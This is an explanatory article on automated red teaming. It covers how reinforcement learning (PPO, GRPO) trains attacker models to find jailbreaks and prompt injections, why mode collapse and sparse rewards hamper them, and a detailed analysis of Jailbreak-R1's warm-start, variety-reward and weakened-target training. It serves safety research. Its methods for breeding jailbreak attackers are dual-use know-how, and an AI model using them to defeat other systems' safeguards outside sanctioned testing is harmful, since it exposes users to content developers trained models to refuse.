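# Why reinforcement learning struggles in automated red teaming: missing attack knowledge, mode collapse and sparse rewards

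## How reinforcement learning trains a model to find jailbreaks

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. In AI, the term covers any structured search for a system's risks, whether by people or by other AI systems. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes manual, automated and mixed methods. Much of the red teaming of language models is a search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by placing the request inside a piece of fiction. A related attack, prompt injection, hides an instruction in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes.

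Human testers cannot cover everything users may type. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it within 16 hours, after hostile users provoked it into posting racist and sexual tweets. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses Tay as an example of why developers need automatic as well as manual testing, because the cost of paid annotators limits the number and variety of failures they find. Repairs for a known failure include blocking certain phrases, removing the training text behind the bad answer, and training the model to make that answer less likely.

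This last kind of training needs many attacks, which gives developers a second reason to automate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), human exercises produce valuable examples, but not in the volume and variety that training requires. GPT-Red is an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, mainly to find prompt injections. In a replica of an earlier contest, it found a working attack on the model GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Its training does not explain the whole margin. The technical paper on the system, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports that the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did better once it could try drafts on the target. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

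Some automated red teaming methods instruct an existing model to write attacks, and others search for strings of characters that break the target, often with access to its internal workings. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker using only a score for each attempt, so it doesn't need that access. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives another reason to use reinforcement learning. The attacks that matter in a web browser unfold over many steps, and signs of success are rare and come late. Reinforcement learning can handle this because it doesn't need a score at every step, although it does need some attempts to succeed.

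### One training step

The basic set-up has three models. The attacker writes attacks, the target is the model under test, and the judge is a classifier that decides whether the target's answer was harmful. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, describe the loop in a form that most later work shares:

1. A harmful request, x, goes from a prepared list to the attacker.
2. The attacker writes a prompt, y, intended to make the target fulfill the request.
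3. The target receives the prompt and produces an answer, z.
4. The judge scores the answer, in the simplest case with 1 for a harmful answer to the original request and 0 for anything else.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights, so that prompts with high scores become more probable and prompts with low scores less so.

The loop then repeats with the adjusted attacker. The target stays fixed in this basic version, though some developers train it at the same time.

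Current systems keep the same principle but add parts. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) adds a goal generator, which supplies the requests, and allows the judge to be a language model, a small classifier or a fixed rule. GPT-Red can test drafts on the target before it submits a final attack, and only the final attack earns a reward. Wallace and colleagues also had to close loopholes in the scoring. For example, they reject a prompt that already contains the forbidden content and only asks for a translation, because the answer gives the user nothing new.

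### The objective

Training looks for the attacker that maximizes

E[R(x, y, z)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the attacker being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the prompts it might write for a given request, and π₀ is the model it started from. R is the reward based on the judge's verdict. E is the average over requests, the attacker's prompts and the target's answers, all of which are random.

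The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the divergence is the average, over prompts the attacker writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between a prompt's probability under π and its probability under π₀. For a prompt that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, this logarithm is about 2.3. A larger β penalizes the divergence more heavily.

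In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) describe the penalty as a way to keep prompts close to natural language, since gibberish may earn a reward yet reveal little about what ordinary users will encounter. Perez and colleagues used it to stop the attacker from collapsing onto a single high-reward prompt. A small β leaves the attacker free to pursue reward, while a large one keeps it near a starting model that may be poor at attacks.

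### PPO and GRPO

The average in the objective covers every prompt the attacker could write, so training has to use samples instead of computing it exactly. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, and each gets an advantage, which is how much better or worse it scored than some baseline. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words and word fragments) in prompts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Larger advantages in either direction produce larger changes.

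Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far one batch can move the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to reuse each batch for several updates. Reuse saves data but can change a model so much that its performance collapses. PPO therefore compares the new probability of each choice with its probability when the batch was drawn. Once the ratio of new to old passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favors, say above 1.2 or below 0.8, the algorithm gives no credit for moving it further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO with these limits averaged 0.82. The same method without any limit or penalty averaged −0.39.

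PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the reward from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, points to two drawbacks. The value model is usually about as large as the model under training, and it must learn to make a prediction at every token although the reward normally arrives only at the last one. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, drops the value model. The attacker writes a group of n prompts for the same request, and the group supplies the baseline:

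Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Aᵢ is the advantage of the i-th prompt, rᵢ is its reward, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight prompts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in a prompt gets that prompt's advantage. GRPO keeps the limits on each update and subtracts the KL penalty directly in the objective, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward token by token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses many more samples per input prompt than other methods, because it calculates each attempt's advantage entirely by comparison with the others in its group.

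Guo and colleagues prefer GRPO to PPO for red teaming for two reasons. First, variety is a property of whole prompts, which GRPO compares within a group, whereas PPO estimates advantages token by token. Second, they argue that comparing prompts within a group helps when rewards are scarce, although there is no difference to compare when every prompt in the group fails.

### Measuring success

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate, often on a standard list of requests such as *HarmBench* (2024), which contains 510 harmful behaviors. The name hides a choice. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published rates count the share of requests for which an attack succeeded, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow for each request. With one try, the rate is the average probability of success.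 With K independent tries, a request on which each try succeeds with probability p yields at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try (p = 0.01), it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for a method with 392 sampled answers per request and 31% for a rival with one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the plain requests from another study, without a jailbreak, 50 times each to the model Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes its answers more random. They recorded at least one success on 83% of the requests.

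An average one-try success rate also can't be converted into a rate for several tries. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% no matter how many tries are allowed. If each of the 100 requests instead has a 20% chance of succeeding on each try, the one-try rate is the same, but the rate over ten tries is about 89%. Some researchers therefore also measure effort. Guo and colleagues, for example, report the average number of attempts before a success, with a maximum of five.

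Every measured success rate also depends on the judge. Let α be the true one-try success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. The expected measured rate is TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two targets. During training, the same errors affect the reward. If only 1% of attempts truly succeed, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of harmless answers, about 85% of the rewards go to attempts that failed.

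### Measuring variety

An attacker can achieve a high success rate by finding the same weakness repeatedly, but this teaches the developer little. Researchers therefore also report how varied the attacks are, usually with two measures.

Self-BLEU measures overlap in wording. BLEU, a score first used for machine translation, counts the short word sequences that one text shares with a set of reference texts. For a set of attacks V,

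Self-BLEU(V) = the average, over each attack t in V, of BLEU(t, all other attacks in V)

A low value means varied wording. The number of texts also affects the value, so *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) compares attackers by drawing 100 random subsets of the same size from each one's successful attacks and averaging the subsets' scores.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much attacks differ in meaning. A separate model turns each attack into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The distance between two attacks is commonly 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This catches paraphrases that share few words and would therefore count as varied under Self-BLEU. Neither measure identifies an attack's strategy, meaning its general approach rather than its wording. For example, two prompts on unrelated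 subjects may be far apart in embedding distance but rely on the same fictional framing.

Variety also means little unless the attacks succeed, because even random text is extremely varied. Hong and colleagues compute both measures only on prompts whose answers pass a given toxicity threshold. They caution that even then, a handful of very different attacks can score well while missing most of the prompts that would work.

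### From the first attackers to the three problems

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker, also based on Gopher, wrote opening questions, and a smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Before fine-tuning, half a million of the attacker's questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on most of the questions that drew those replies (a supervised warm start), then trained it with an older algorithm related to PPO, using a KL penalty at three strengths.

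At the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had led the attacker to repeat a successful question about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. At the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries.

This concentration on a few near-identical attacks is called mode collapse, and it has persisted in models newer than those of 2022. Hong and colleagues saw it with PPO and traced it to the objective, which rewards successful attacks but gives no extra reward for new ones. In preliminary runs for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single target.

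Guo and colleagues, whose method Jailbreak-R1 appeared in June 2025, placed mode collapse among three problems that reinforcement learning meets in this task:

- **Missing attack knowledge.** The attacker's earlier training has taught it little about jailbreaks, so it has difficulty finding effective prompts by trial and error.
- **Mode collapse.** The attacker fits itself too closely to the reward and repeats almost the same successful attack.
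- **Sparse rewards.** Direct signs of success are so scarce that the attacker has little from which to learn.

Of these problems, only mode collapse seriously affected the 2022 experiment. Its target model gave offensive replies often enough to provide a warm start and regular rewards, but a model thoroughly trained to refuse may not provide either.

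## Why the three problems arise: a worked example

A hypothetical attacker trains with GRPO and gets 16 tries at each request. Its reward is 1 when the judge records a success and 0 otherwise. One strategy it can write works half the time, but its earlier training included so few jailbreaks that it uses this strategy only once in 10,000 tries. Everything else it writes fails. The set-up resembles the real experiment in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), which trained an attacker with groups of 16, a reward for success alone and a KL penalty with β = 0.005.

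### From missing knowledge to sparse rewards

The attacker's chance of success on one try is the chance that it uses the strategy, multiplied by the chance that the strategy works:

p = 1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1/20,000

Tava's attacker made 16 tries at each of 96 requests, or 1,536 tries, before every update. At that rate, the hypothetical attacker would succeed about once every 13 updates.

Now suppose a supervised warm start on example attacks leads the attacker to use the strategy once in 50 tries. The strategy works no better than before, but p rises to 1 in 100, and a round of 1,536 tries yields about 15 successes. For this attacker, rewards were sparse because it lacked attack knowledge.

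Rewards can also be sparse because the target is very robust. If even the best strategy works only once in 10,000 attempts, an attacker that always uses it will still almost always fail, and more examples of that strategy wouldn't help.

### How often a group provides a signal

A group provides no signal if all 16 tries fail or all 16 succeed, because every advantage is then zero. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

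1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

| Success rate per try (p) | All 16 fail | All 16 succeed | Group provides a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 (before the examples) | 99.92% | about 0% | 0.08% |
| 0.001 | 98% | about 0% | 2% |
| 0.01 (after the examples) | 85% | about 0% | 15% |
| 0.04 | 52% | about 0% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 0.03% | about 0% | about 100% |
| 0.99 | about 0% | 85% | 15% |

An attacker that succeeds 99% of the time gets a signal as rarely as one that succeeds 1% of the time. The more successful attacker has little left to learn about success, but it may have learned only one way to succeed.

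Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but each extra try requires another answer from the target and another verdict from the judge. For half the groups to contain at least one success, the attacker needs 69 tries per request at p = 0.01, 693 at p = 0.001 and about 13,900 at p = 1/20,000.

Differences between requests make the problem worse. The formula's curve is concave, so a mixture of easy and hard requests always yields fewer useful groups than the formula gives for the average success rate. In the extreme case where 4 requests in 100 always succeed and the other 96 never do, the average success rate is 4% and the table gives 48%, but no group provides a signal. In Tava's runs, the share of groups that provided a signal was also below the formula's values, at 39% when the median success rate was about 4% and 89% when it was about 40%.

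### Why early successes carry so much weight

Suppose exactly one of the 16 tries succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the success has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. If eight tries succeed, each success has an advantage of only 1. For yes-or-no rewards with success rate p, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the advantage as √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure.

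Early in training, at p = 0.01, about 93% of the groups that provide a signal contain a single success. Training therefore strongly reinforces a small number of prompts. Because the same weights produce all the attacker's output, similar prompts for other requests also become more probable.

If the attacker has several equally good strategies, chance determines which one supplies most of the early successes. That strategy then appears more often, so it produces more successes and gets more updates. If a later group has four successes, three from strategy A and one from strategy B, each success has an advantage of about 1.7, so A gets three times as much reinforcement as B, although neither works better.

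GRPO gives a rare successful strategy a large advantage only when nothing else in its group succeeds, so it can still be poor at promoting rare strategies. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct solutions before and after GRPO training. Training usually raised the probability of solutions that were already likely but rarely raised that of the least likely ones, a pattern the paper calls rank bias.

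### The best possible attacker under the objective

The pressure to collapse doesn't come only from luck in sampling. It is also present in the training objective, as one can see by working out which attacker would maximize it exactly. For a single request, let R(y) be the average reward of prompt y, which here is its probability of success. Written out as sums, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

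where the sums run over all possible prompts. R(y) is the same as β log exp(R(y)/β), so the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The product π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) becomes a probability distribution after division by its total over all prompts, Z:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

In terms of this distribution, the objective is

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the attacker. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The best attacker is therefore π*, which gives each prompt its starting probability multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

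GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this solution to compare any two outputs, a and b. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π₀(a) / π₀(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

Suppose attack a succeeds 50% of the time and attack b 40%. With β = 0.005, the exponential factor is e^20, or about 485 million. Even if attack a starts out 1,000 times less probable than attack b, it ends up about 485,000 times more probable. The only benefit of still using the slightly weaker attack is a smaller KL penalty.

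A larger β reduces the concentration but also limits learning. At β = 0.1, the same 10-point edge multiplies relative probability by only 2.7, so both attacks remain in regular use. But if an attacker starts out using its one good strategy once in 10,000 tries, it would use that strategy in only about 1.5% of tries at the optimum. If example attacks first raise the starting rate to once in 50, the optimum rises to about 75%. The attacker's starting knowledge therefore matters more when the penalty is strong enough to preserve variety.

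With β = 0.005, the ideal attacker would use the good strategy in almost every attempt, even if the strategy's starting probability were one in 10,000. This ideal solution takes into account every prompt with a nonzero starting probability, including those that are never sampled in training. A real attacker has to write a prompt that uses the strategy and see it succeed before it can learn to favor the strategy. Missing knowledge and sparse rewards are therefore mainly sampling problems, while collapse can occur even with perfect optimization.

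In the ideal case, only a starting probability of exactly zero cannot be raised, because multiplication leaves it at zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue, more optimistically, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the solution gives every action some probability if the starting model does. This is correct if collapse means that every alternative has a probability of zero, but it is little use to a developer whose attacker writes the alternative once in 485 million tries.

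### When each prompt always succeeds or always fails

The factor of e^20 applies only if the same prompt can succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Tava's target always chose its most probable next token, so in principle it gave the same answer to the same prompt every time. If the judge is also consistent, R(y) is either 0 or 1.

Here, all successful prompts earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues show that outputs with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other at any value of β. Suppose one strategy works in 50% of its wordings and another in 40%. With a weak penalty, the ideal attacker drops the wordings that fail, which raises the odds of the first strategy relative to the second by a factor of only 1.25. Any further concentration has to come from the training process.

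An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that training can go further. They asked a language model with 3 billion parameters for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was correct. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. With the ordinary objective, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. Most of these runs settled on 1, which the starting model favored. The starting odds alone can't explain the runs that settled on 2.

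*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. The KL penalty opposes that pressure but doesn't remove it. The paper instead divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that training aims to sample outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

### How real GRPO differs from the ideal

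GRPO doesn't maximize exactly the objective above. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where its updates would stop changing the policy, ignoring the limits on each update. They found two differences from that objective.

Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, σ, has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient, β, by σ. At a success rate of 1%, σ is about 0.1, so a β of 0.005 acts like 0.0005. At 50%, σ is 0.5, so the same β acts like 0.0025. As the attacker approaches a success rate of 100%, σ shrinks again and the penalty loses most of its effect.

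The other difference lies in the penalty itself. GRPO estimates the divergence of the attacker from its starting model, but the gradient of that estimate, which determines the update, corresponds to the divergence in the opposite direction. The resting point is therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) / (1 − A(y)/β)

where A(y) is the average advantage of prompt y against other prompts from the same trained attacker. The exponential has disappeared, and the result is less extreme. For two attacks that start out equally probable and succeed 50% and 40% of the time, the formula for very large groups gives about 98.8% and 1.2% at β = 0.005. That is a ratio of roughly 80 to 1 instead of 485 million to 1. The weaker attack would still turn up occasionally, but nearly all of the attacker's output would consist of the stronger one.

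*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the lower limit on probability ratios in each update tends to spread a model's output, while the upper limit tends to concentrate it, so adjusting the two limits can slow or prevent a collapse. Some developers omit the KL penalty. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves it out because recent work found its effect on reasoning tasks negligible or harmful. Without the penalty, the ideal solution puts all probability on the prompts with the highest reward.

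### Evidence from other language-model training

Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety outside red teaming. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects people's preferences. The models trained by reinforcement learning performed better on unfamiliar inputs, but their output was less varied. The researchers measured variety among several answers to the same input and among answers to different inputs, because a model may give each question a different answer but phrase them all alike.

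More recent work follows the loss during training by measuring entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain of every token. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they intervened. They tested eleven open models with three training algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. An equation with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relationship:

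performance = −a · e^H + b

H is the entropy. Performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a when no entropy remains.

Cui and colleagues also explain that entropy falls when training reinforces tokens that are already probable and rises when it reinforces rare ones. In their experiments, the first effect was stronger almost throughout. In the worked example, the two effects occur in turn. The mixture of strategies becomes more varied as the good strategy grows from 2% of the attacker's output to 50%, and the variety disappears again as it grows from 50% to 99%. Tava's measurements are consistent with this sequence, since variety rose at first in two of three runs and eventually declined in all three.

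Other experiments suggest that successes cause most of the decline. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. Entropy also depends on the limits on updates, the reuse of older samples and the diversity of the training data. *CoRPO* (2025) cites work in which reinforcing only correct answers reduced variety, while penalizing only wrong answers improved results for any number of tries. Penalizing only failures does little for an attacker that has not yet succeeded, because GRPO assigns no penalty when every attempt in a group fails.

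Low entropy alone doesn't prove that training has gone wrong. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy close to zero early on, yet its 3- and 7-billion-parameter models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark. The same drop in entropy harms a red-teaming attacker more, because it has to find many different weaknesses, while a model solving problems may need only one good method for each. Entropy, like Self-BLEU and embedding distance, also doesn't identify an attack's strategy.

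### How collapse makes rewards sparse again

The formula for a group's signal assumes that tries are independent, and mode collapse makes them less so. Suppose an attacker has an average success rate of 40%, but writes the same prompt 16 times for each request. If the target answers that prompt the same way every time, all 16 tries succeed or all 16 fail. The share of groups with a signal falls from almost 100% to zero, although the average success rate is still 40%. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes the same link in reasoning models, where lost diversity leaves less information for further training and eventually lowers performance.

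Mode collapse can also bring back the original lack of knowledge. If the developer fixes the target's weakness to the favored strategy, the attacker needs its other strategies, but training may have made them as rare as the good strategy was at the start. If the attacker uses them once in 10,000 tries and they work half the time, it is back to one success in 20,000 tries.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after a model's initial training, describes how such a decline leads to further decline. Training reinforces whatever succeeds, which makes the output less varied and reduces exploration, so later successes come from an ever narrower range. In one logged run with a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

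Rewards can disappear late in training even with a safeguard against entropy loss. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a run that used one of Cui and colleagues' remedies, which restricts updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as the model's answers grew to the maximum length and stopped giving results in the required format. Around that time, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and accuracy stayed near zero for the rest of the run.

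## Jailbreak-R1: one training method aimed at all three problems

The worked example suggests three ways to help an attacker: teach it useful strategies before reinforcement learning begins, reward variety, and make early successes more frequent. Guo and colleagues combined all three in Jailbreak-R1, which they trained in three stages from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They also trained a second attacker, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, which skipped the first stage, to see how well reinforcement learning works without example attacks.

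### A warm start on 2,000 examples

The first stage is a supervised warm start, which the paper calls a "cold start". The data came from WildTeaming, a public collection of jailbreaks found in real use. Guo and colleagues discarded very long prompts and prompts that no longer matched their original request, then used clustering to choose a varied set of 2,000.

Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model used each of these prompts as a pattern to write a short plan and a new attack for another request. The same model was then fine-tuned on these plans and attacks rather than on the original prompts. Because the model had written the examples itself, they were close to its usual output. In the terms of the worked example, this stage raises the starting probability, π₀, of strategies that the attacker would otherwise rarely try.

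The examples also taught the attacker to plan. Reasoning before writing an attack didn't improve the untrained model's results, but it helped considerably after the fine-tuning. Some of the warm start's benefit may therefore come from better planning rather than from knowledge of attacks.

### A warm-up that rewards relevance and variety

The second stage uses GRPO on 1,000 requests, with six attempts in each group. No target takes part yet. The reward has two terms:

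R_warm = R_topic + R_div

R_topic is 1 if the attempt still pursues the original request and 0 if it doesn't. A small classifier trained on about 7,000 examples labeled by GPT-4 decides which. R_div rewards an attempt for differing from the other on-topic attempts in its group. The training program measures similarity in wording with Self-BLEU and similarity in meaning with embeddings, then ranks the attempts by the average of the two. The most repetitive attempt gets 0, the most distinctive gets 1, and the others are spaced evenly in between. Off-topic attempts get 0 for both terms. If four of six attempts stay on topic, those four get total rewards of 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2.

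Without the topic condition, the attacker could earn the variety reward by changing the subject. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the subject affects embeddings by having a language model write attacks on 50 requests using known strategies, then comparing the attacks in pairs. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, the average cosine similarity was 0.72 for attacks that shared both request and strategy, 0.65 for those that shared only the request, and 0.35 for those that shared only the strategy. Changing the request therefore reduced similarity about five times as much as changing the strategy.

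Ranking ensures that some attempt always earns the full variety reward, even if the attempts barely differ. But six near-copies earn the same total as six very different attacks, so a rise in this reward isn't evidence that the attacker has become more varied. The ranking also compares only attempts at the same request, so an attacker could use the same six framings for every request and still collect the full reward.

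### Three weakened targets

The third stage adds the target and the judge. In the published code of Guo and colleagues, the target is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about 1 billion parameters. To make attacks succeed more often, the researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of harmful answers and saved three versions, each with its safety weakened to a different degree. The attacker trained against the weakest version first and the most robust last, using a different part of a 5,000-request list for each. *Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in early 2025, had already used rewards from weakened targets.

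The reward in this stage is

R_train = 1 + R_div if the judge records a success, and 0 otherwise

Even the most repetitive successful attack therefore earns more than any failed one. An experiment by Song and colleagues shows the risk of a looser rule. Their attacker normally earns a variety reward only if the target's answer passes a threshold for harmfulness and relevance. When they lowered the threshold to zero, the variety score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the one-try success rate on 30 HarmBench requests fell from 67% to 41%.

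The variety term also lets the attacker learn from groups in which all six attempts succeed, which would provide no training signal if only success were rewarded. With the variety term, rewards in such a group run from 1 to 2, giving the most distinctive success an advantage of about 1.46 and the most repetitive one about −1.46. Training can therefore continue to favor unusual attacks after success has become routine.

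However, the variety term has no effect when only one of the six succeeds. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the single success gets an advantage of √5, or about 2.24, whether its reward is 1 or 2. When all six fail, there is still no signal. The variety reward therefore offers no protection early in training, when successes are rare and a few lucky ones can determine which strategy the attacker adopts.

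Weakening the target can help with this too. If it raises the chance of success on each try from 1% to 20%, the share of groups with at least one success rises from 6% to 74%. The share with at least two successes, where the variety reward can take effect, rises from 0.15% to 34%.

### Results with and without the examples

Guo and colleagues tested both attackers on HarmBench against eight models. The success rates below are shares of requests. The diversity score combines similarity in wording and in meaning, and is higher when attacks are more varied.

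| Target | Success with warm start | Success without | Diversity with warm start | Diversity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5% | 71.0% | 0.978 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 53.5% | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Claude 3.5 | 36.0% | 31.0% | 0.983 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47.0% | 30.5% | 0.987 | 0.870 |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.5% | 53.0% | 0.970 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.5% | 42.0% | 0.956 | 0.882 |
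| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.5% | 76.0% | 0.974 | 0.861 |
| Vicuna 7B | 89.5% | 91.5% | 0.968 | 0.871 |
| Average | 65.3% | 56.1% | 0.975 | 0.864 |

The warm start improved attack success on seven of the eight targets and attack variety on all eight. The researchers conclude that, without prior knowledge of jailbreaks, reinforcement learning tends to settle on a local optimum, where it finds attacks that work and stops searching for others.

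A comparison with other methods supports part of this account. The strongest rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, builds a library of strategies by trial and error without training the attacker's weights. It averaged 52.3% for success and 0.918 for diversity. Jailbreak-R1-Zero, the version without examples, succeeded more often on average but produced less varied attacks. The paper describes both of its attackers as having the highest diversity scores, but its table contradicts this for Jailbreak-R1-Zero.

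The examples may have increased variety simply because the researchers had chosen varied prompts behind them. The comparison can't separate the effect of having examples from the effect of having diverse ones. It also uses only one reported version of each attacker, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if the training were repeated.

The examples were not essential either. Jailbreak-R1-Zero learned to succeed on more than half the requests without them, perhaps because the warm-up kept it on topic and the weakened targets supplied rewards. A warm start can matter more in other set-ups. *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that training stalled because an untuned attacker rarely produced a successful attack that stayed on topic.

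The benefit also didn't grow steadily as targets got harder. It was largest on Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 8B, at 16.5 percentage points each, but only 5 points on Claude 3.5, the hardest target for the full version. On Vicuna, the version without examples did better by 2 points, which is four requests if the test used HarmBench's standard set of 200. Vicuna was the easiest target for both versions, so extra knowledge could raise the success rate only slightly.

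Jailbreak-R1-Zero was also more efficient, averaging 1.72 tries per successful attack compared with 2.05 for the full version, with a limit of five. The difference may partly reflect which requests enter the average. If the average covers only requests that the attacker eventually broke, the full version could have broken the same 56 requests in 100 as quickly as Jailbreak-R1-Zero, plus nine harder ones that raised its average. Those nine would account for the whole difference if they took about four tries each. Alternatively, Jailbreak-R1-Zero, whose attacks were less varied, may have returned to its most reliable attack sooner.

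### Whether the method prevents mode collapse

Guo and colleagues also tracked the attackers from stage to stage. The warm start substantially raised both success and variety. The warm-up then reduced the number of tries needed but had little effect on the success rate, and an attacker trained without it ended up slightly less varied. Overall, however, the researchers describe the training as moving toward higher success and lower diversity, so the variety reward may have slowed the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it.

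These tests removed whole stages and left the variety reward in the final one, so they don't show how narrow the attacker would have become without that reward. The KL penalty may also have helped keep attacks varied. Its coefficient β was 0.04 in the final stage, eight times the value in Tava's experiment. At this setting, a success rate 10 points higher would multiply an attack's relative probability by only about 12 in the ideal solution.

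The high diversity scores are also weaker evidence than they appear, because they use the same kinds of similarity as the training reward. Song and colleagues tested the released attacker with a different measure. They pooled attacks on many requests and calculated the distances between the attacks' embeddings, before and after removing the information that identified the request. Before the removal, Jailbreak-R1 ranked first of ten attackers on HarmBench and second on AdvBench, another list of harmful requests. Afterward, it ranked fourth on HarmBench and eighth on AdvBench. Much of its apparent variety on these lists came from the range of subjects in the requests.

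In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) compared variety among attacks on the same request, so differences in subject between requests couldn't raise the score. Their own attacker, which converses with the target over several turns, had no explicit variety reward. It scored 0.201 on HarmBench, where Jailbreak-R1 scored 0.199, and 0.206 on a second list, where Jailbreak-R1 scored 0.214. An attacker can therefore reach about the same variety by other means. This doesn't prove that the reward in Jailbreak-R1 was useless, since the two attackers differ in many ways and Xiong and colleagues used a separate term to keep entropy up.

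*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a variety reward improved some runs but made training less stable, and that other runs collapsed.

### Whether weakened targets produce a better attacker

The evidence for the third stage is a graph of reward during training. Guo and colleagues took an attacker that had completed the warm-up and trained it against the original target. The reward fluctuated, whereas it rose steadily when they used the three weakened versions of the target.

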